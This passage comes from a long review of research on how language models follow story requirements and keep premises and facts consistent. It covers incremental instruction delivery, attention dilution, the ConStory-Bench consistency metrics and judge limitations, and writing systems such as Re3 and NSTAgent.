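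Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, used CS4 to look for the parts of two small models that matter most for creative writing. They replaced the output of one part at a time with its average value and measured how far the scores fell on CS4 and another story test. Disabling some of the most important parts made the models better at answering trivia questions. Their results don't show whether newer models handle long lists of requirements better. CS4's score also includes the share of requirements met, so a part could look important for creativity when it instead helps the model follow instructions.

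### Requirements that arrive one at a time

CS4 gives the model all the requirements in one prompt. In a real conversation, a writer may ask for a story about a town, read the draft, and only then add the requirement that nobody there can lie.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, tested how spreading requirements over several messages affects a story. They wrote 160 short-story tasks in six genres and gave each one to six open-weight models in two ways. In one version, the model received every requirement at once. In the other, it received them over five to nine messages and replied to each before seeing the next. This produced 960 matched pairs of final stories. A judge scored both stories in each pair against the same full list of requirements, so only the timing of the requirements differed.

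One of the tasks, "The Last Human", takes place on a generation ship, a spacecraft whose voyage lasts longer than a human lifetime. When the requirements arrive separately, each calls for a different amount of rewriting:

| New requirement | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| The story is about an android maintenance worker on a generation ship | Write a first draft |
| She believes she is the last human alive | Give her loneliness, and probably new reasons for what she does |
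| The story is in the second person | Change almost every sentence |
| It includes the phrase "cold silicon dawn" | Change one sentence |
| She is really an android with a broken memory chip | Plant clues and make her false belief plausible |
| It ends with her opening a hidden room of children asleep in ice-cold pods | Write a new ending and explain why she never found the room before |

The first message is ambiguous, because an "android maintenance worker" could be an android or a person who repairs androids. A model that sees the whole list can tell which is meant, but one that sees only the first message might reasonably write about a human mechanic. The fifth message would then contradict a draft the model has already rewritten three times.

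When the requirements arrived gradually, the final stories' average adherence fell from 0.852 to 0.742, where 1 means that a story fully meets every requirement. The rating for structure and coherence fell from 3.231 to 2.755 on a five-point scale. Both fell for all six models. The ratings for craft and for how well a story suited its genre fell about half as much as the structure rating. Characterisation barely changed, and originality rose slightly.

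Singh and colleagues combine adherence and structure into one score, which they call Creative Integrity:

CI = A(S − 1) / 4,

where A is adherence and S is the rating for structure. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the five-point scale into one from 0 to 1. A story with A = 0.9 and S = 3 scores 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.45. A perfectly structured story that meets no requirements scores 0, as does a hopeless jumble that meets all of them.

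The average Creative Integrity score fell from 0.488 to 0.347, which is 71.2% of its original level (95% confidence interval 68.2% to 74.3%). The score reflects both adherence and structure, so the 29% loss is not the share of requirements the models dropped. With gradual delivery, average adherence was at 87% of its original level and structure, on the scale from 0 to 1, was at 79%, so more of the loss came from structure.

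Gemma 4 12B kept 87.8% of its score, GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the six models, kept 75.0%, and Granite 4 H Tiny kept only 45.4%. Models that scored higher with a single prompt also tended to keep more of their score, although Singh and colleagues treat writing ability and robustness to gradual delivery as separate properties. Gemma ranked first on both measures, and Mistral 7B and Granite were the bottom two on both. The rank correlation is 0.83, though with only six models this is weak evidence.

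Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra did most of the scoring, without knowing which model had written a story or how the requirements had been given. Three people also rated the quality of 50 pairs of stories. On average, they rated the structure of the single-prompt stories 0.527 points higher, close to the AI judges' difference of 0.476. By their average ratings, the single-prompt story had the better structure in 35 pairs, the worse in 10, and tied in 5.

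The three readers often disagreed about individual stories. Their agreement on structure was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 50 pairs, so the human study is decent evidence of an overall difference in structure. It is much weaker evidence about adherence, which these readers didn't score. In a separate set of 30 pairs, an AI judge and a human reader agreed 63% of the time on which story followed its requirements better, or whether they were tied.

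### Requirements kept but not integrated

A story can contain everything a writer asked for without fitting it together. Suppose a model has written a mystery in which a clerk steals some money and lies about it, and the next message adds that nobody in town can lie. The quickest fix might look like this invented example:

> Nobody in Harrow Ferry could lie. The constable asked the clerk whether he had taken the money. The clerk said nothing, so the constable went to fetch his fingerprint powder.

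The premise is now true in the story, which would probably get full marks on a checklist. But a clerk who refuses to answer has more or less confessed, so the plot still fits a town where people lie. To integrate the premise, the model would have to replace the investigation with another source of suspense.

Singh and colleagues suggest that gradual delivery encourages this kind of local patching. A model that has the full list can plan the story around it, whereas a model that gets the requirements one by one will have established characters and events before the later ones arrive. In 180 pairs where both stories had the same adherence score, the single-prompt stories still had better structure by 0.239 points (95% confidence interval 0.135 to 0.343), about half the gap across all pairs. Singh and colleagues cite this as evidence that missed requirements aren't the whole problem.

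I expect their explanation is at least partly right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the way the requirements were given affects adherence by itself.

 Gradual delivery usually lowers it. When the two stories tie, the gradual one has often gone unusually well, or the single-prompt one unusually badly.

This selection could bias the result in either direction. If stories that do well on adherence also tend to do well in other ways, the 180 pairs make gradual delivery look better than it is, and the true effect on structure is larger than 0.239. The other ratings fit this pattern, since among these pairs the difference in craft disappears and the gradual stories rate higher on originality, genre and characterisation. But models can also follow more requirements while writing less coherent stories, as CS4 showed. Some gradual stories may have tied only because the model crammed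 in every late requirement, and selecting those stories would exaggerate the gap.

Equal scores don't guarantee equal adherence either. Two stories can both score 0.9 while missing different things, such as a required phrase in one and the heroine's true nature in the other. The judge also makes mistakes. Gradual stories usually score lower, so when one ties, the judge is more likely to have scored it too high. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is "conditional rather than experimental" and doesn't identify a cause.

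The model may have missed some requirements because it neglected earlier messages, even though those messages and its drafts all stayed in its input. Gradual delivery also makes the model rewrite its story four to eight times, while the single prompt requires no rewriting. Repeated revision could damage a story even if the model recalled every requirement perfectly.

A late requirement can also lead a model to break an earlier one. In "The Raven's Cure", the sixth of eight messages requires the story to be exactly six sentences long. The next two add a revelation about the raven and a new ending. A model that appends a sentence for each will produce eight, even if it has retained the required length when it starts revising.

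### The same problem outside fiction

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in six other kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces.

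They measured the quality of a model's best attempts separately from how much its results varied between attempts. The best attempts got only slightly worse, but the results became far less reliable. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong. Singh and colleagues couldn't make this distinction because their comparison has only one story per model for each version of a task.

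Early answers also cause problems for different reasons in the two studies. If someone asks how long a boy will need to make his snowballs, without saying how many he wants or how fast he works, the model should ask for those details or wait for them. In Singh's tasks, the first message asks for a story, so writing one immediately is reasonable, and the problem comes from having to revise it later.

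Two conditions from Laban and colleagues' experiments would be useful for fiction. One lists all the pieces of an instruction in a single message, to check that splitting it up hasn't made it harder to understand. The other reveals the pieces gradually and then repeats them all in a final message. If this reminder restored a story's adherence but not its structure, neglect of earlier messages would explain the missed requirements, and the old draft would probably have caused the poor structure. A third condition could give the model every requirement at the start and then ask for several rewrites without adding anything. If those stories also got worse, rewriting alone would explain some of the decline.

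It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading models of late 2026. Singh and colleagues tested six models with only 7 to 20 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits per parameter. Laban and colleagues found losses in much larger models too, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the study's six tasks was fiction. Gemma 4 12B lost only about an eighth of its Creative Integrity despite its small size, so the best current models may lose even less.

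## Holding a premise over thousands of words

A longer story is more likely to break its premise, even if the model's error rate per sentence stays the same. Suppose each sentence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the Harrow Ferry premise, independently of the others. A 500-word story has about 33 sentences, so about 97% of such stories would keep the premise throughout (0.999³³ ≈ 0.97), compared with about 55% of 9,000-word stories, which have about 600 sentences.

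Researchers have also proposed reasons why the rate of slips itself might rise as a story goes on. The prompt becomes a small share of the text the model reads, and the model's own sentences become most of it. An early slip can become a fact that later scenes build on, and a good ending may need planning that next-word training doesn't teach. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and much of it comes from small models.

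### The prompt's share of attention

To predict the next token, a transformer gives every earlier token an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, so each new sentence competes with the prompt for them. If the prompt has P tokens, the story so far has t tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the prompt's share is

P / (P + t).

For a 60-token prompt, that is 9% after 600 tokens of story and 0.5% after 12,000 tokens, or about 9,000 words.

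Real attention is uneven, but it can fall in a similar way. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put short instructions such as "A positive text:" before the text that older models were writing, and attention to the instruction closely followed a curve of this shape. The instruction's effect weakened too. In passages of 512 tokens, the first half had the requested sentiment 92% of the time and the second half 75%. Newer models follow their prompts well in stories of about that length, so if they have the same weakness, it must appear later.

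The prompt's share of attention does not have to shrink, however. Attention weights depend exponentially on scores that the model computes, so adding 3 to a prompt token's score multiplies its weight by about 20 before the weights are rescaled. Doing this for every prompt token would keep the prompt's share at 9% through all 12,000 tokens. Training could teach a model to do this when the prompt matters.

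*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) proves that in a broad class of transformers, the prompt's direct influence must eventually fade, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of the text in tokens. But the result is informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where P is the prompt's length in tokens and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, Δ was typically 17 or 18. For a 60-token prompt, the threshold is then above a billion tokens, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must lose the premise over the length of a novel.

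Xiang's measurements are more relevant to stories. Xiang took pairs of prompts, some of which differed in a single word, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal states as it processed the passage. In trained models, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly as t⁻⁰·⁶, so after 1,000 tokens it was about a quarter of what it had been after 100. However, the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with the prompts, so remembering the prompt would hardly have helped the model predict them.

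When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to offset the dilution of attention, models followed instructions better, which is evidence that dilution causes some of the loss in instruction-following. The models also started to repeat the instructions.

A test with longer outputs supports the same conclusion. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), two small Qwen2.5 models had to write a diary with 40 required sections. While the larger model was completing its sections, its attention to the words stating the requirements spiked at regular intervals. Attention to such words often dropped just before a model skipped a section, repeated itself or stopped. These failures could also cause the drop in attention, since a model stuck in a repetitive loop can continue it without using the instructions. A diary's structure is also easier to maintain than a premise, because each heading makes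 the next one more likely.

### The story so far

Xiang distinguishes the trace a prompt leaves in a model's internal states from the trace it leaves in the text. The text can preserve information that the internal states lose. For example, the prompt's language remained detectable in what the models wrote freely, even though its internal trace faded about as fast as that of a one-word change.

A premise could survive in the same way. If the first chapters of a Harrow Ferry novel contain four-minute trials and alarming dinner conversations, a model can continue the pattern without relying much on the prompt. But if the novel opens like the flood story, with a ferrywoman who talks only to cows, the early text would fit any river town. When a magistrate questions someone in chapter nine, only the prompt makes a lie less likely.

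If this is right, a model should follow a premise for longer when it affects every scene than when the story mentions it only once. To check this, a tester could write two openings for the same premise, one that uses it and one that is only consistent with it, and have a model continue each for 5,000 words. If the model breaks the premise more often after the second opening, that would support the explanation.

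The text can also preserve mistakes. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a 100,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna about a videotape that plants false memories in anyone born after 1990. The model wrote each chapter from the prompt, an outline and a running summary that it revised after every chapter. In one chapter, a Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book she repeats the error, giving her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

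More structured notes don't remove the danger. In another story, which the model wrote using an explicit narrative state, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane a few chapters in. The new name went into the notes, and the old one never appears again.

Dr. Vale's two birth years, 1961 and 1963, are inconsistent but don't break the premise, because both are before 1990. Another character's birthday moves from March to October 1994, which leaves him just as vulnerable to the tape. A checker looking for contradictions would flag both changes, while one checking only the premise should pass them.

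### Planning an ending

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-word training can fail to teach planning even when the task is simple. They tested this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, each through a series of numbered points. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route from the centre to the goal.

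The puzzle is easy to solve backwards because only one link leads into each point. But during training the model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one, so after the first step it only has to find the link that starts at the previous point. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned the other steps, there is almost nothing left in the training data from which it can learn that one. The story models of 2018 made little use of their prompts for a similar reason.

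The models, which included GPT-2 Large, learned their training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles they chose the first step no better than chance. With five paths, they were right about one time in five. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end. Models that learned to write the route in reverse, starting from the goal, could solve the puzzle.

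Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same thing could happen with novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist has to decide the backstory before writing the conflict. In training, a model is given both before it predicts the resolution, so it can learn to deduce resolutions without learning to plan for them. They expect such a model to generate arbitrary conflicts and backstories, then force a contrived resolution. They offer this as a conjecture and acknowledge that it's hard to test.

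It also applies more to plots than to premises. The prompt supplies the Harrow Ferry premise, but the writer has to plan how a theft could stay unsolved for 9,000 words in a town where a few direct questions would solve it. A model that writes out its reasoning first can choose the solution before starting the story, much as the puzzle models succeeded when they could start from the goal.

Models may do some planning even without written reasoning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes a test that pushes a model towards a certain word and checks whether the few words before it, such as an article or adjective, change to fit. But planting a clue in chapter two requires planning much further ahead.

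### ConStory-Bench

Li and colleagues, who found the hospital receptionist with the mismatched names, released ConStory-Bench in March 2026 to measure how often long stories contradict themselves. It has 2,000 prompts, which OpenAI's o4-mini adapted from existing stories and writing requests. Of these, 751 give the model a minimal plot, and the rest ask it to continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and ending. Nearly all the prompts call for 8,000 to 10,000 words. One prompt asks for a story about a dog that has lived on table scraps and must switch to a strict diet because of chronic pancreatitis.

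An automatic checker, also based on o4-mini, then works as follows:

1. It goes through the story once for each of five categories of error and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and marks each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and an explanation.
4. It collects the results in a standard format, so that a person can look up every quotation.

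Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors:

| Category | Error types | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | False or lost memories, impossible knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | 61% |
| Factual details | Changed appearances, confused names, mismatched numbers | 63% |
| Narration and style | Shifts in point of view, tone or style | 35% |
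| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, people in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements | 60% |
| World | Broken core rules, broken social norms, inconsistent geography | 57% |

Overall it found 55% of the errors, and about 12% of its reports were false alarms. Two professional web novelists found only about 14% on average. They earned a dollar per story and checked all 200 in two days, so people can probably do better.

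### Consistency error density

A longer story has more room for mistakes, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. Consistency error density is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors / (words / 10,000).

A 7,500-word story with three errors scores 3 / 0.75 = 4.0 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better. Wan and Chen report that the released code counts error types rather than individual contradictions. Three wrong birthdays in a story count as one error if the checker files them all under the same type.

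These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
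| Kimi K2, September 2025 version | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Li and colleagues conclude that most models still make a considerable number of errors. That seems to overstate GPT-5's error rate, at least by their own count. If the checker is as accurate on natural errors as on planted ones, GPT-5 made about one error in every seven stories (0.09 × 0.884 / 0.55 ≈ 0.14).

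Most of the models also failed to follow a very plain instruction. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote 8,000 words or more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 2% of its stories. Density doesn't penalise this, so Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by

words / (1 + errors).

This scoring method gives a 10,000-word story with one error the same score as a flawless 5,000-word story. It corrects the bias towards short stories but rewards padding.

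None of these scores measures how well a story keeps to its premise. A novel of consistent lies in Harrow Ferry could get a perfect error density of 0, like the story about Tom and his beery coat. Only a few of the 19 error types, mainly broken core rules, concern a premise.

World errors were rare in these stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.043 per 10,000 words, or about one every 230,000 words. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the prompts describe ordinary life. A story about a dog on a low-protein diet has few rules to break, while any conversation in Harrow Ferry could break one.

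### Where the errors appear

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. Length and error count had a correlation of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A constant error rate, such as one bad sentence in a thousand, would produce proportional growth. If models got steadily worse as the prompt became a smaller share of the text or as early slips built up, the count should rise faster than the length. The roughly proportional growth is some evidence against a large effect within 10,000 words, unless the checker hides a faster rise by missing more errors in longer stories.

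Li and colleagues also report that contradictions cluster around the middle, between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Their averages are mostly a little earlier. Here they are for four of the error types:

| Error type | Original fact | Contradiction | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting dates | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Inconsistent geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Broken core rules | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
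| Shifts in point of view | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, the average rule violation comes about 3,500 words in and 2,100 words from the passage it contradicts. Shifts in point of view happen within a few hundred words, so they are unlikely to be failures of long-range memory.

Errors spread evenly through a story would have an average position of 50%, so an average near the middle doesn't prove that errors cluster there. For contradictions, though, that average is earlier than chance would predict. A contradiction involves two passages, and if both were placed at random, the later one would be, on average, two-thirds of the way through. Models may introduce most of their facts early and contradict them soon afterwards, or the checker may be less thorough towards the end.

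Errors also tend to occur where the model is less certain of its next word. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one word is certain and 1 bit when two words are equally likely:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Passages with errors had 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (1.28 bits versus 1.07) and 12% higher for a 30-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues suggest that a writing system could check its work whenever entropy rises above a threshold.

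This might work, but many contradictions involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they're correct. A fairer comparison would use correct passages that contain similar details. Low entropy can also be a bad sign. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats persistently low entropy as a sign of overconfidence and repetition, so an alarm that responded only to uncertainty would miss a model that confidently repeats itself.

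### When the judge misses errors

Checking a story for contradictions gets harder very quickly as the story grows. A 9,000-word story with 600 sentences has about 180,000 pairs of sentences that could contradict each other, and a 100,000-word novel has about 22 million. No judge compares every pair, and in September 2026 Wan and Chen showed how this affects consistency error density.

They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge complete stories of three lengths, which an early version of their writing system had produced from 20 prompts:

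| Story length in words | Error types found | Types per 10,000 words | Contradictions found | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The density of error types was about 40% lower in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and it fell by about as much again at 100,000 words. Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text, rather than to greater consistency in the longer stories.

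Part of the 40% drop has a simpler explanation. Each type counts only once per story, and there are only 19 types, so their density would tend to fall with length even if the judge were perfect. The density of individual contradictions, which has no such limit, still fell by 26%. Wan and Chen have other evidence that judges miss errors in long stories. When they planted contradictions, a weaker judge than their final one found 93% of them in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

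Their correction is to have the judge report errors from a stretch of roughly the same size in every story:

1. Insert a marker before the last few chapters, so that about 10,000 words follow it. In a 10,000-word story, the marker goes before the first chapter.
2. Give the judge the whole story, including everything before the marker.
3. Tell it to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker.
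4. Divide the number of contradictions by the number of words after the marker.

Suppose chapter 1 of a 40-chapter Harrow Ferry novel says that nobody in town can lie. If the clerk lies in chapter 38, the error counts even though the rule appeared some 90,000 words earlier, but a lie in chapter 12 doesn't count.

The judge still has to find the earlier passage, so Wan and Chen tested this ability in their final judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by planting 120 pairs of conflicting statements, some about 100,000 words apart. The judge reported all of them, though it put one in the wrong category. But the statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test gives little evidence that the judge would catch an implied contradiction, such as a constable dusting for fingerprints in a town where he could simply ask. The judge also wrongly reported a contradiction of the relevant type in 25% of control passages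 that contained none. It filed each planted contradiction under about four types on average, which inflates the total.

These are the corrected results for stories that two models wrote from running summaries. In each pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes first and GPT-5.6 Luna second:

| Target length in words | All contradictions per 10,000 words | Memory contradictions | Broken core rules |
|---|---|---|---|
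| 10,000 | 9.17 / 6.65 | 1.18 / 0.53 | 0.90 / 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 / 8.97 | 1.62 / 1.02 | 1.03 / 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 / 9.10 | 2.01 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 / 9.37 | 2.09 / 1.35 | 0.67 / 0.55 |

The apparent improvement with length disappears. Most of the increase in contradictions comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words, and some of it may be due to how the stories are checked. The judge reads the whole story at 10,000 words, including opening chapters where there is little to contradict, but at every other length it reads only the end, after thousands of words have established facts.

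Memory contradictions, in which characters forget their past or remember things that never happened, became more common in longer stories, but broken core rules did not. This may be because the model received the prompt and outline again before every chapter, so its input always included the rules in the prompt, but included details from early chapters only if the summary kept them. Chance may also have affected the result, since broken rules are rare and the figures for 100,000 words come from only about 50 stories per model.

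These densities are not comparable with those from ConStory-Bench. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000-word stories in a single response and Wan and Chen counted error types, it scored 5.43, nearly fifty times GPT-5's 0.113 on ConStory-Bench. The newer model is very unlikely to be fifty times less consistent. The two tests used different judges with different instructions, and the instructions greatly affect the results. On 20 stories of 10,000 words, Wan and Chen's judge raised almost three times as many alerts with the marker before the first chapter as with no marker. The proportion of real errors among the alerts hardly changed, so the judge had missed most of the errors when there was no marker.

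Checking whether a long text keeps its premise should be easier than checking whether it is consistent, because the judge has to compare each sentence with the premise rather than with every other sentence. A tester could give the judge the premise and 2,000 words at a time, and ask for every passage that breaks the premise. Covering a 100,000-word novel would take 50 readings. Some violations would still need context from elsewhere in the book. For example, if the premise is that a clerk can't lie, a judge that sees only his denial that he has the coins can't know that they are in his pocket.

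## Methods that keep a story on its premise

The simplest way to stop a model from dropping a premise is to repeat the premise before every chapter. Doing this also helps show why the model dropped it. If the reminder stops the clerk of Harrow Ferry from lying in chapter nine, the premise had probably left the model's input or lost its influence there. If he still lies, the cause is probably something else: the model may be following a familiar plot that needs a liar, or it may not have worked out what the premise rules out.

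Published systems usually repeat the premise and change several other things at once, so a better overall score doesn't show which change helped. Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what gets worse, are more informative.

### Re3: a plan in every prompt

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) built *Re3* around GPT-3. It turns a premise into a story in four steps:

1. **Plan.** An instruction-tuned GPT-3 adds a one-sentence setting, up to three characters and an outline with three points.
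2. **Draft.** For each outline point, the plain GPT-3 writes four passages of 256 tokens. Before every passage, a program builds a new prompt from background material, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the full text of the last passage.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-3 actually writes about ten versions of each passage. One small classifier scores them for coherence with the story so far and another for relevance to the current outline point, and the program keeps the best.
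4. **Edit.** The system keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation. It checks the new passage against the list and tries to correct any contradictions.

At first, the background material includes the premise, the setting and the characters. Later, a retrieval model keeps only the parts most relevant to the latest passage, so the premise can be left out. During a flood in Harrow Ferry, for example, the retrieval model might well keep the ferrywoman's description and omit the rule about lying. The outline is always included again, so it has to contain the premise.

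Readers judged 64.0% of Re3's stories faithful to their premise, compared with 44.0% for plain GPT-3. In a separate comparison, Re3 scored 65.3% and a GPT-3 trained further on long Reddit stories scored 49.3%. The premise could drop out of either baseline's input, so some of Re3's lead probably comes from putting the premise back into its own input.

The ablations suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

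| Part removed | Faithful to premise | Complete Re3 in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 50.7% | 63.7% |
| Rewrite | 42.7% | 63.3% |
| Edit | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Removing the rewrite step hurt the results most. Without it, GPT-3 often departed from the plan, even though the plan was in every prompt.

Choosing among ten versions can make up for this. If each passage has a 30% chance of following its outline point, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The classifier still has to recognise the right one, and it was trained only to match passages with their summaries. It could easily accept a passage that has the right subject but breaks the premise. Current models follow short prompts much more reliably than GPT-3 did, so they would probably gain less from choosing among ten.

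An outline can also introduce mistakes. In one premise, Shannon has lost her father and is determined to finish college when a time portal takes her to the 19th century. The outline leaves out college, adds a love interest called Jaxon and has Shannon discover that her father is alive in the past. The story follows this outline, and near the end Jaxon assures her that her father is "alive and well".

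A generous reader could accept this as a twist, but Re3 would not have caught a plain misreading either, because none of its later steps compares the outline with the premise. If an outline changed "nobody in Harrow Ferry can lie" to "lying is illegal in Harrow Ferry", every reminder would reinforce the wrong premise.

The outline did help with a smaller error. The story first introduces Jaxon as the boyfriend of Shannon's friend Hannah, but later passages return to the planned romance.

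Each story took about 450 calls to GPT-3 models and cost a few dollars. About 360 of those calls went to a smaller model, mostly for the edit step, which did not affect faithfulness. The system that looked for contradictions scored 0.684 on a purpose-built test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Longer prompts also gave the model more text to copy. An earlier instruction-tuned GPT-3 often repeated sections of the prompt in the story, so Yang and colleagues drafted with a GPT-3 model without instruction tuning and filtered out passages that copied the prompt.

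### NSTAgent: keeping track of the story

Wan and Chen, who corrected error density by judging a fixed window of each story, also built a writing system, NSTAgent, in September 2026. It first expands the user's prompt into a description of about 300 words, then into an outline that gives every chapter a title, a summary and a target length. The outline doesn't change once writing begins.

The model then writes one chapter at a time. Its prompt contains the user's original request, the whole outline and the current narrative state, but no text from earlier chapters. The narrative state has three parts, shown here with invented entries:

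| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition | The clerk is in the ferry office, with the coins in his pocket, avoiding the constable |
| Past events | Completed events that may matter later and aren't already in the outline | The clerk took the coins while the magistrate was at supper |
| Future requirements | Clues, questions and promises that later chapters must settle | Somebody has to ask the clerk about the money |

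After each chapter, the model submits one update. It replaces the whole entry for any character whose situation has changed, adds new events, adds new requirements and removes the ones it has settled. For the requirements F after chapter *t*, the rule is

Fₜ = (Fₜ₋₁ ∪ added) \ resolved.

Suppose the constable finally asks the clerk about the money in the next chapter, and the clerk confesses. The model then removes that requirement and rewrites the clerk's entry to put him in jail. It might also add a requirement for a trial.

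The model also has tools to read an earlier chapter, search all the chapters for a detail, or correct an exact passage. Another tool accepts a finished chapter only if its length is within 20% of the target. This solves the problem that stories written in one response often miss their target length. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to write a 10,000-word story that way, only 21% of its first attempts were within 20% of that length.

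At 10,000 words, the methods produced these numbers of error types per 10,000 words:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one response | 6.225 | 5.428 |
| Knowledge graph (DOME) | 9.607 | 6.861 |
| Several agents with a compressed history (StoryWriter) | 7.395 | 5.163 |
| Rolling summary | 5.981 | 4.638 |
| NSTAgent | 4.541 | 4.852 |

NSTAgent was clearly best with DeepSeek, but the rolling summary did slightly better with Luna. Wan and Chen also counted individual contradictions in the Luna stories, and the difference between those two methods wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a story this short into an ordinary summary. DOME did worst with both models, even though it made about 3,500 model calls per story with DeepSeek, so more elaborate memory doesn't always help.

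NSTAgent's advantage is clearer in longer stories. This table gives its contradictions per 10,000 words, with the change from the rolling summary in brackets:

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.39 (−30%) | 6.83 (+3%) |
| 20,000 | 8.35 (−24%) | 7.70 (−14%) |
| 50,000 | 8.91 (−22%) | 7.70 (−15%) |
| 100,000 | 7.24 (−39%) | 7.22 (−23%) |

Part of the drop at 100,000 words may come from the judge missing more errors in such long stories, but error density did not fall in the rolling-summary stories, which the same judge checked.

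In an ablation with DeepSeek on 20,000-word stories, contradictions rose from 8.35 to 9.40 per 10,000 words without the narrative state, and to 9.79 without the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters. Both rates were still lower than the 10.92 with a rolling summary. The models used the correction tool at most about twice per story on average. As with Re3, the benefit seems to come from having the right information while writing rather than from fixing the text afterwards.

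These results are weak evidence about the effect of repeating a premise, because the rolling-summary system also put the original prompt and the outline before every chapter. The two systems differ in how they track facts that the story itself has established. NSTAgent's state has no section for the rules of the world, so a rule such as "nobody can lie" reaches each chapter through the prompt and perhaps the outline.

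Wan and Chen measured consistency and writing quality, not premise adherence. Their quality judge used five criteria written for each prompt, some of which may have concerned the premise, but the paper reports only the average score. An experiment could test the effect of repeating the prompt by running NSTAgent on the same outline with and without the original prompt before each chapter, then counting the stories that break their premise.

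To enforce a premise, a judge could compare each finished chapter with the original prompt and send it back if the clerk lies, much as the tool rejects chapters of the wrong length. Using the prompt rather than the outline would also catch a misreading in the outline, unless the judge misread the premise in the same way.

NSTAgent's stories are much cheaper than Re3's were, but they cost more than stories written in a single response. With DeepSeek, a 10,000-word story cost about 17 cents using NSTAgent and 2 cents in a single response. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent cost $1.32 and the rolling summary cost $1.39.

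### Telling a lie from a mistake

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes another structured memory, NarraWorld. It records facts about the world, each character's beliefs, unresolved developments, and possible continuations.

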